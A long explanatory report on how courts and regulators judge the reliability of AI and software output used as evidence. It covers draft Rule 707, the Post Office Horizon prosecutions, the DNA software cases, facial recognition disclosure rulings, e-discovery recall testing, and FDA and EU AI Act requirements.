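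A draft committee note, which would guide judges but is not part of the rule, lists what they should usually consider, starting with whether the inputs are good enough. That includes whether the training data represents the population in the case. If the patient has HIV and the company trained its software almost entirely on people without it, the doctor's lawyer has a good objection. However, a count of the software's errors among patients with HIV would be more direct evidence than a description of the training set.

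The judge should also consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Suppose the auditor tested the software on X-rays taken on the day doctors diagnosed tuberculosis. The patient's X-ray was taken four months before her diagnosis, when the signs would probably have been fainter, so the 6% miss rate may be much too low for images like hers. The false positive rate matters more here, because the software flagged her, and that rate could also be too low if the healthy people in the test had unusually clear lungs.

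The judge should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. In this case, the lawyer should be able to produce the original image, the software version, the threshold and the score, so that the doctor's expert could run the same image again. If the company has withdrawn that version, the expert can't check the flag, however well the software did in an audit.

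A third-party audit bears most directly on the committee's point about evaluation by organisations independent of the developer. The judge should consider whether such evaluations exist and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access the system, for example through a research licence. A favourable audit would count for less if the developer had chosen the auditor and allowed nobody else to test the software. The draft note doesn't define independence, so lawyers could argue over whether an auditor who depends on the developer for future work qualifies as independent.

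Finally, the judge should ask whether the opponent has received information about how and why the process works comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. This could help expose selective use of AI. Suppose the patient's lawyer tried five programs and submitted only the result that flagged the X-ray. If each program wrongly flags 8% of healthy X-rays and their mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will flag a healthy X-ray. The doctor's lawyer needs to know about the other four programs, but the draft doesn't expressly require anyone to disclose them.

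### When nobody can explain the system

The draft note starts from the position that if nobody can explain a process, as with most neural networks, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not established its reliability. Taken alone, that position would exclude output from much of modern AI, however accurate it is.

But under the draft, an expert can overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The expert doesn't have to explain the reasoning behind each output. The committee compares this to the way a witness who relies on long experience must explain how that experience leads to a reliable conclusion.

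A low error rate can make up for a process nobody can explain, but the judge still has to consider inputs, records and access. This is a compromise in the dispute over whether testing outputs is enough. In exceptional cases, convincing validation tests and objective studies could replace the expert witness.

The committee doesn't say what counts as a low rate of error, which should depend on the case. A false positive rate of 8% might be tolerable when the flag supports other evidence that the disease was visible in March, but it would be alarming if the flag were the only evidence. The judge should also ask how many cases the rate is based on, since a low rate from a small test may be luck.

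Even after a judge admits the output, the jury may have trouble assessing it. The expert who satisfied the judge before the trial may not have to testify again before the jury. The opponent can offer contrary studies, call another expert or point out that the software has given inconsistent answers, but can't cross-examine the software. The committee therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors and not to assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

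### Objections and replies

Most commenters on the first draft thought "machine-generated" was too broad, because so much ordinary evidence comes from machines. Changing the term to "artificial intelligence" only partly solves this. The committee took its definition from a 2020 law, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A simple sales forecast in a spreadsheet might fit this definition. The rule would still apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, which should exclude many trivial cases.

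A second group of critics considers the rule redundant. The American Bar Association has argued that existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose". The American College of Trial Lawyers replied that without the rule, parties could use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The critics are right that Rule 702 is already enough when an expert testifies, but it is written for witnesses, so the supporters have the better argument when no expert does.

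In Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida lawyer objected that the rule's premise is wrong because AI output is not testimony and doesn't express a human opinion. That is a fair description of software, but a test of reliability is still needed. If neither the hearsay rule nor Rule 702 applies because software isn't a person, the case for some other safeguard is stronger. According to testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one witness at the January 2026 hearing wanted the committee to write standards specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms meant for human experts. The drawback is that the same output would then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

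Whether the rule is premature depends partly on how often parties offer AI evidence without an expert. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait to see how AI develops. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already offer such evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Published decisions are a poor guide to how common this is, because a judge who admits evidence without an objection may never write about it.

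The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for using AI without an expert could look like an invitation to go without one, particularly if experts are expensive. The committee says in its draft note that it does not intend this, and the revised version normally requires an expert. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case, while others thought this too strict because unbiased validation tests might be enough. The exception for "exceptional circumstances" is a compromise, but judges could disagree widely about what those words mean.

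### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for comment yet. It first wanted advice from technology experts and lawyers, and scheduled a symposium for 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* explains that one of the questions was whether the rule is necessary.

The symposium does not appear to have settled the matter. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the next day, still described judges as considering rule changes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of concerns about burdens on litigators, the speed of technical change and the difficulty of defining AI.

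Rule 707 therefore remains a draft with no legal force in early December 2026. The committee has agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A judge can still ask the questions in the draft note when applying Rule 702.

The committee is handling deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI, separately from Rule 707. The dispute over a deepfake is about whether the evidence is genuine, while Rule 707 is for output that everyone agrees came from AI. Ontario is preparing civil court rules on both subjects (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

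### The English presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so a party offering a computer record has not had to prove this first. The presumption grew out of older cases about devices such as traffic lights.

Criminal courts used to be stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing section 69 in 1997. It thought the section failed to address the main causes of error, such as people entering the wrong data, and that someone who had merely received a computer record might be unable to vouch for the machine. Parliament repealed the section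 in 1999, which left the presumption that the computer was working properly.

The Post Office relied on computer records to prosecute about 700 people between 1999 and 2015. Most ran local branches and kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data from Horizon. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

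In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The presumption made Horizon harder to challenge because defendants needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence in their records. But the presumption was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions. Experts for both sides discussed Horizon at Misra's trial, so the jury heard that the system might be unreliable. The Court of Appeal put much of the blame on the Post Office's failure to investigate properly and disclose what it knew. A stricter rule of evidence would have helped only if it had brought the Fujitsu and Post Office records into court.

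The presumption that a machine was working properly also doesn't show that a particular output is right, which is the most important question for AI. The tuberculosis software can work exactly as its developers intended and still miss 6% of cases. English criminal law is more demanding about information that a person supplied to the machine. If the accuracy of the machine's statement depends on that information, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party offering the statement to prove that the information was accurate.

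The Ministry of Justice consulted from January to April 2025 on how criminal courts should handle evidence produced by software, but the consultation did not itself change the law. One difficulty is deciding which evidence to scrutinise, because nearly every criminal case now involves digital material and few people want a trial about the reliability of every text message. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists suggested a compromise in which a party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known faults, error logs, changes and any audits. If those records gave reason to doubt the system, that party would then have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

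## What have courts accepted and refused in practice?

The judges in the best-known court cases assessed a program's output, such as a DNA match or a teacher's performance score. But they faced some of the same questions as an auditor, including whether tests on other cases were enough and who should be able to examine the code.

### A DNA match from eight or nine cells

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest at the home of Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony conviction made it illegal for him to have one. The chest belonged to his roommate. An analyst at the state police laboratory concluded that skin cells on the pistol came from three people. The analyst used STRmix, a program created by a scientist at a New Zealand government institute, to estimate how much DNA each person had left. The smallest share was 7%, or about eight or nine cells. STRmix linked that share to Gissantaner with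 a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these DNA results if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability if he didn't. It is not the probability that he contributed, because that also depends on the other evidence. If the other evidence gave a one-in-a-million chance that Gissantaner's DNA was on the gun, a ratio of 49 million would raise it to about 98%. Even if his DNA was on the gun, he might never have touched it, since he and his roommate shared a home and could have passed DNA to each other.

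The trial judge excluded the result. Duke Law (2020), in a note by one of the scholars who filed a brief in the case, explains that the judge focused on whether the laboratory had properly tested STRmix on mixtures this complex. A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, relied on evidence about process, inputs and errors:

| | Evidence |
|---|---|
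| Process | An FBI audit confirmed that the laboratory followed national guidelines, and the analyst had begun training on STRmix more than a year earlier |
| Inputs | The laboratory had tested mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied only 4% of the DNA, or only 26 picograms (trillionths of a gram), compared with 7% and 49 picograms on the gun |
| Errors | In a study of 300,000 people who were not in a mixture, STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% |

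The FBI's audit was the closest thing in the case to a third-party audit, but it covered the laboratory's procedures, not the program's error rate.

The laboratory's summary of its tests had not mentioned mixtures like the one on the gun. It later supplied data on similar mixtures, but without the false positive rates. Sutton held that Rule 702 does not require "unstinting perfection" in presenting test results, and that Gissantaner's lawyer could raise the gap before the jury. The government had offered the trial judge more data, but the judge had declined it. Sutton also held that studies by a program's own developers can count if other scientists review them before publication. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, and at least two of the studies were by people not involved in developing it.

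This was good evidence that STRmix works in general. It was weaker evidence for a contributor who supplied only 7% of the DNA, well below PCAST's 20% minimum for three-person mixtures. Newer studies, including one that combined tests from 31 laboratories, did include smaller shares. But the missing false positive rates would have been the most direct evidence of how often the Michigan laboratory would link an innocent person to a mixture like this one. The case also came before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which gives judges less freedom to leave such doubts to the jury.

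### The source code of TrueAllele

A month earlier, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division had been much less willing to rely on published tests. The case concerned TrueAllele, a competitor of STRmix made by Cybergenetics. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, TrueAllele linked Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the program's source code before they cross-examined its developer, Mark Perlin.

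Cybergenetics regarded the code as a trade secret. It offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach of the agreement. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. The defence expert also wanted to run and test the code.

The prosecution argued that this was unnecessary because 36 validation studies had already tested TrueAllele. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Perlin had written six of those and given professional guidance on the seventh. None of the 36 had examined whether the code correctly carried out the method Cybergenetics described. Upturn, which filed a brief, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies.

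The judges also worried about the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. It too had passed validation studies. When outside experts finally got its code, they found that it left parts of the DNA profile out of its calculation without alerting the user, which could overstate the case against a suspect. The medical examiner stopped using the program.

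STRmix was a more doubtful example. The briefs described a coding error that affected 60 criminal cases in Australia, but the judges acknowledged that testing, rather than reading the code, had first revealed STRmix's errors. In STRmix (2021), the program's developers replied that some of the briefs' claims about it were wrong. The developers have an obvious interest in the dispute, as did the groups that wanted the code.

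The court ordered Cybergenetics to provide the code under a protective order, which would forbid the defence to use it for anything else. It did not decide whether the jury could hear the DNA result. Other defendants who want such code must show a "particularized need" for it, and a judge should consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
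2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's secrets;
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

One of the court's arguments was that nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value the way they can check a breath test against a blood test. This is true of a single ratio, but researchers can make DNA mixtures from known people and count how often the program points to someone who isn't in them, as they did with STRmix.

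Researchers can't confirm very large ratios by counting how often non-contributors get them. If a program's probabilities are correct, no more than one non-contributor in 49 million should get a ratio of 49 million or higher. If researchers test 300,000 non-contributors and none scores that high, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 100,000 would. To confirm the stronger claim, they would need about 150 million tests with no score that high. A jury that hears "49 million" therefore has to trust the program's code and its model of how DNA behaves well beyond the range that anyone has tested.

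### Whether outsiders can check the DNA tests

NIST spent several years reviewing how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. In a June 2021 draft, it concluded that there was "not enough publicly available data" for outsiders to assess how reliable these methods, including the software, are. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft and released the final version in December 2024 (NIST, 2024).

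Several forensic laboratories said that outsiders had already reviewed their validation studies during accreditation, and they invited NIST to review the studies privately too. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) declined, arguing in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* that a private review would only change "trust the laboratory" to "trust the NIST authors", when other scientists needed the data itself. The same objection applies to any third-party audit that publishes its conclusion but keeps the evidence confidential. Readers may have good reason to trust the auditor more than the company, but they still can't check the result.

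Butler and colleagues also consider it inappropriate to apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case, because DNA mixtures differ in so many ways. In several studies over the past two decades, different laboratories got a wide range of results from the same mixtures. A sample has no single true likelihood ratio, since the figure depends on the analyst's assumptions as well as the software. Butler and colleagues still call programs like STRmix the best available tool for deciding whose DNA is in a mixture, as long as laboratories have tested them on known samples of similar complexity. They take no position on individual cases, so their review neither supports nor undermines the result against Gissantaner.

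### What the police must disclose about a face search

In face recognition cases, prosecutors often avoid the question of admissibility by using the software only to find a suspect. A witness then identifies the suspect from photos, and the jury hears from the witness.

In 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. A state analyst searched for his face using a still from a security camera, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to New York City's police, where an analyst picked a still and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then chose Arteaga's photo from sets of six. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey.

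Francisco Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the facial recognition search in his case. The prosecution provided two, the matched photo and the list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest because the witnesses, not the software, had identified Arteaga. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. If the software had returned the wrong man, the witnesses would have been choosing from a set of photos that didn't include the robber. One of the other candidates might have been the robber. The appellate judges knew almost nothing about the software's errors and gave that as a reason for disclosure. They still allowed the jury to hear the witnesses' identifications.

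New Jersey's highest court narrowed this ruling in June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a murder case. An informant identified a man on video by his nickname, "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram username. Police searched for the face in his profile picture. The prosecution disclosed results that seemed to come from two searches. Miles was eighth on a list of ten candidates in one, and five photos of him filled the first five places in the other. The police report described a "positive match". The state police had no record of the search when the prosecution asked about it.

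The trial judge had ordered the prosecution to hand over the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. Fasciale rejected this as too mechanical and divided the items roughly as follows:

| Items ordered for Arteaga | Position in Miles's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Only if the defence shows a particular need |
| 3. Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Same as the code, if the information is proprietary |
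| 4–5. Error rates, how they were calculated, and results in NIST's tests | Disclose measures of performance, including public records of error rates |
| 6–7. Original photo, edited copies and a list of the edits | Disclose |
| 8–10. Matched photo, candidate list, scores and what the scores mean | Disclose |
| 11. Size, sources and management of the photo database | Disclose information about the database |
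| 12–13. Analyst's report, notes, name and qualifications | Disclose |

This is close to a list of what an auditor would need to judge a single search. The opinion describes such basic information as the minimum for a fair trial in most cases, but not a fixed checklist. It treats the code differently partly because Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know whether the code would help. Disclosing the basic information first makes sense, since a defence expert can hardly explain why the code matters before learning which program the police used. Fasciale had also written the TrueAllele decision five years earlier, when he was on the lower court, and he applied the same test of particular need in both cases.

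None of these decisions settled whether a jury may hear that software matched a defendant's face. A January 2025 ruling in Ohio concerned a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the judge likened a match from Clearview AI's software to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own to justify a search. Cyber Daily reports that prosecutors were seeking an appeal. Clearview states that its results are inadmissible in court. In Minnesota, a court held a hearing on whether face recognition met the state's standard for scientific evidence. Rege, who testified there as an expert, argues in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations* that the technology is well established but should be used as an investigative tool, not as a "smoking gun".

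### Scores that affect jobs and prison sentences

The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS, which owned the program, kept its method secret. The district didn't check the scores, although it acknowledged that mistakes in the data or the code could make them wrong. Even if a teacher found an error, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores.

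In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' main claim go to trial. The US Constitution requires fair procedures before a public employer takes away a protected job, and the judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. If the teachers won, the remedy would be for the district to stop using the scores this way, not for SAS to reveal its secrets. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

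The judge rejected a separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use fairly imprecise methods. So the teachers did not need to prove a high error rate, which would have been hard without the data.

A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted a risk score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for committing more crimes, and mentioned this when ruling out probation. The developer would not disclose how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

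The court held that using the scores was fair, partly because Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records that went into them. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence as well. But the court prohibited judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required each report to include warnings. These tell the judge that:

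- the developer keeps the method secret;
- nobody has completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many people from ethnic minorities as high risk;
- users need to monitor the tool and adjust it as the population changes;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

The court knew of validation studies from other states, including one in New York that found COMPAS accurate enough, but had no error rate for Wisconsin. The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score without showing how much to discount it, so a judge who reads "high risk" followed by five warnings could reasonably ignore the score or give it nearly full weight. Checking the inputs also protects a defendant from only some mistakes. If Loomis had answered every question correctly but the program had added up his points wrongly, neither he nor the judge could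 have found out.

The Court of Appeal in England required more of the police in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition cameras in Cardiff after he had been in range of them. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their actions might affect people of different races and sexes. The court held that the force had breached this duty because it had never checked, or asked anyone independent to check, whether the software was biased.

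The manufacturer said that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups, but it kept the details confidential. An officer had looked at 290 alerts and found that 66% of those for men and 82% of those for women were wrong. Those figures couldn't establish whether the software had a higher false positive rate for women, because the system deleted the faces of people who didn't trigger an alert, and nobody knew how many men and women had walked past.

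The court held that the force had broken its duty by not making reasonable efforts to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. The court said the manufacturer's wish for secrecy was understandable but did not excuse the force, and that having an officer check each alert was not enough. (Bridges also won on other grounds, including that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.) The force could have met this duty with an independent test, so the ruling gives public bodies a reason to commission audits even if nobody has shown that their software is biased.

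### How lawyers test software that searches documents

In large American lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of its own emails and files for documents the other side has requested. Software can learn from lawyers' decisions about some of the documents and predict which of the rest are relevant. Because each side searches its own files, the other side wants evidence that the search hasn't missed too many relevant documents.

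Lawyers usually measure this by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Recall of 80% means the search missed 20% of them. Another measure, elusion, is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Like accuracy, elusion can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If they make up 1% of the collection, a search that finds none of them has an elusion rate of only 1%.

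A 2018 order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust case, in which buyers accused chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices, sets out a way to estimate recall. After a search with this kind of software, a lawyer who knows the case reviews 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody had read them. The lawyer isn't told which group a document came from. For a collection of one million documents, the results might be:

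| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Never read | 800,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 16,000 |

The search found about 90,000 of 111,000 relevant documents, so recall is 81%. Most of the roughly 21,000 it missed are among the unread documents, because that group is very large even though only about 2% of it is relevant. The 95% interval for that 2% runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%, and this uncertainty alone means recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 85%.

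The order describes recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with a good search, but doesn't treat it as a pass mark. The decision also depends on what the search missed. Missing 20,000 copies of a delivery schedule might not matter, but missing one email in which two companies agree on a price could change the result of the case. The side that ran the search must therefore show the other side any relevant documents in the sample that the search missed, unless they are legally privileged.

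This test doesn't require access to the software's code, and it would work equally well for a search by a language model or by people. It depends on the judgment of the lawyer who reviews the sample. Blind review prevents the lawyer from simply agreeing with the software, but the lawyer works for the side that ran the search and may have a narrow view of what is relevant.

### Enhanced video and language models

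Courts have been less receptive when the side offering AI output couldn't show how it was produced or get the same result again. In 2024 a Washington State court refused to admit a video that the defence had sharpened with AI software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that forensic video specialists had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

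In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case from the same year, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of what an investment would have earned. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. These answers differ by only about 0.3%, which might not matter in a rough estimate of damages. Even identical answers wouldn't have shown that the figure was right, though, and there was no validation study to show it either. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can decide whether it is admissible.

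A model's mistakes can also discredit a human expert. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's written statement about deepfakes because it cited articles that didn't exist. The expert had used GPT-4o to help draft it. Anyone could look up the citations, so the judge didn't need an error rate for GPT-4o.

Another dispute was over who should search a language model's records. News organisations are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search this sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work. With the whole sample, the plaintiffs can estimate how often ChatGPT copies their articles without relying on OpenAI's search.

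### Can validation replace access to the code?

The decisions on STRmix and TrueAllele conflict less than they seem to. Gissantaner did not complain on appeal about his access to STRmix's code, and Sutton noted that Gissantaner was free to use it at trial. In the TrueAllele case, the New Jersey judges were deciding what the defence could see before a hearing on reliability. A court could follow both rulings by giving the defence the code and then admitting the result.

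They do disagree about studies by developers. Sutton thought review by other scientists before publication was usually enough, while the New Jersey Appellate Division wanted someone without a stake in the program to examine it. Eighteen other courts had refused to order independent access to TrueAllele's code. But the first of them, in Pennsylvania in 2012, relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had helped write both, and several later courts relied on its reasoning. Because the 18 decisions draw on the same few studies, they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent assessments would be.

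Most of the other rulings depended on whether someone outside the company could check the result that mattered. In the chicken case, the other side could read the missed documents in the sample. In Houston, neither the teachers nor the district could check a score, and the teachers' claim survived. *Loomis* is the main exception. The court accepted a score that nobody in the courtroom could recalculate and nobody had validated in Wisconsin, but only with limits on how judges could use it.

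The case for seeing the code is strongest when tests cannot confirm a result, such as a likelihood ratio in the millions, or when the program has changed since it was tested. Even then, running the program is often more useful than reading its code. A defence expert with a working copy of the version used in Pickett's case could test it on mixtures from known people, including some with as little DNA as was found on the revolver, and then look in the code for the cause of any surprising result.

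## What do regulators require before they accept an accuracy claim?

A regulator's decision about the tuberculosis software would affect every clinic that might buy it, while a court decides only whether one jury may hear about one result. Regulators have also set out in more detail than courts what a company has to show. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about diagnostic software before a company can sell it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies will have to assess certain systems against a list of legal requirements before sale, often without an outside check. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually waits until a company has advertised an accuracy figure, then asks what evidence the company had for it.

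### What the FDA asks for

Companies commonly enter the American market through the 510(k) route, by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device and the riskiest ones go through other procedures. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft, is the fullest description of the evidence the agency wants for AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the year from October 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, so a company can use another approach that satisfies the law.

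The evidence has to fit the intended use. Suppose the company sells its software for moving suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's pile. If the software misses a case, the patient waits as long as she would have without it. If the company sells the same software to clinics that have no radiologist, a patient whose disease it misses may go home untreated. For software that helps a radiologist make a decision, the FDA usually relies on a "reader study", which compares how well radiologists do with and without the software.

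The FDA's recommendations on test data deal with many of the problems that an auditor would look for:

- Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. Three or more hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.
- The company should explain how it kept the test data away from the developers.
- If doctors decided the correct answers, the company should report how many there were, what information they had and how much they disagreed.
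- The company should clean the test data only in ways that match what the finished product does. It shouldn't delete blurry X-rays from the test if the software will have to read them in a clinic.

The company should also set its pass mark and justify its sample size before testing, and explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell. Otherwise it could adjust the software after seeing the results.

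The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other things. But a group has to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion only if the company makes a specific claim about it; otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. If the tuberculosis software really missed 15% of patients with HIV, a test on 40 of them would have about a one in four chance of showing a miss rate of 10% or less.

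On process, the draft says the company should describe its model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one, and explain how it chose the threshold. But when the FDA reviews a 510(k) application, it generally doesn't check whether the company follows quality system rules, and it usually doesn't require a plan for monitoring accuracy after sale. Companies do have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

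### A cleared device

In February 2025 the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase-Triage, made by the Israeli company Aidoc. It looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors ordered for another reason, and alerts a specialist if it finds one. It is intended only to suggest which scans to read first, and radiologists still read all of them. Aidoc showed that it was equivalent to an earlier version of the same product.

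Aidoc ran the test itself, on 498 scans from six American sites. Three senior radiologists decided which scans showed a clot. The goal was at least 80% for both sensitivity (the share of clots found) and specificity (the share of clot-free scans left unflagged). Sensitivity was 91.7% and specificity was 91.4%, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 87%.

The summary that Aidoc wrote for publication also gives a positive predictive value of 22.2%, but the published rates work out at 221 clots found and 22 false alarms, so 91% of the flags in the test were right. Nearly half of the test scans showed a clot, and the lower figure makes sense only for a hospital where about 2.6% of scans do. That figure is more useful to a buyer, because few hospitals find clots on nearly half of their scans.

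The summary also lists four other settings for the software. The one with the fewest false alarms had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.1%. If 2.6% of scans contain a clot, a hospital that switched from the default to this setting would get about 460 fewer false alarms and miss about 12 more clots per 10,000 scans.

Aidoc kept the test data away from its developers, and the test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center". Some could therefore be later scans from hospitals that had also supplied training data, a weaker separation than the FDA's draft generally recommends. The summary breaks the test set down by age, sex and scanner manufacturer but doesn't give error rates for any of these groups. Error rates by manufacturer would have been imprecise anyway, since only 97 scans came from Philips machines. If about 47 showed a clot and the software missed 4, the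 interval for the miss rate would run from about 2% to 20%.

The FDA may have seen more evidence than the public can. A buyer who has only the public summary should read it carefully, because these summaries can contain errors. In Aidoc's, one confidence interval begins above its own estimate, and a table of response times lists 243 correctly flagged clots in a test that included only 241. The FDA (2025) cleared a chest X-ray program from the Australian company Annalise-AI in April, but in the published summary the company concludes that its software works on brain scans.

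Annalise's summary describes the limits of its test better. The company tested spinal fracture detection only on X-rays of upright patients, and the product's official description warns that results may differ for patients lying on their backs. But Annalise reused test cases from three earlier applications. Although these cases were separate from the training data, reusing them gave the company more chances to tune its software to the test. Like Aidoc, it published no error rates by group, although it reported the patients' race and sex.

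### Changes agreed in advance

A full new application for every software update would be slow, so the FDA reviews a "predetermined change control plan" along with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The company can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

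The makers of the tuberculosis software might plan to retrain it every year on new X-rays. They could promise to test each version on 400 new patients with tuberculosis and release it only if it misses at most 6% of them at the threshold the clinics use. This plan would have stopped the June update described earlier, which missed 15% at that threshold. It wouldn't cover an unplanned change, such as extending the software to children.

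In June 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote an order for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images and has a plan of this kind. The order places these products in the FDA's middle risk class and sets conditions that all of them must meet.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because a chatbot can produce answers that no plan covers. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

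### What the EU AI Act demands

The AI Act's strictest requirements for products that may legally be sold apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Four of the Act's articles matter most for accuracy.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and the people the system is for. The company, which the Act calls the provider, must record where the data came from, how people labelled it and what gaps it has. It must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. To check whether error rates differ by race, a provider may need data on people's race, which European privacy law protects. Orrick's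 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments passed this year give companies wider legal grounds to use personal data for detecting bias.

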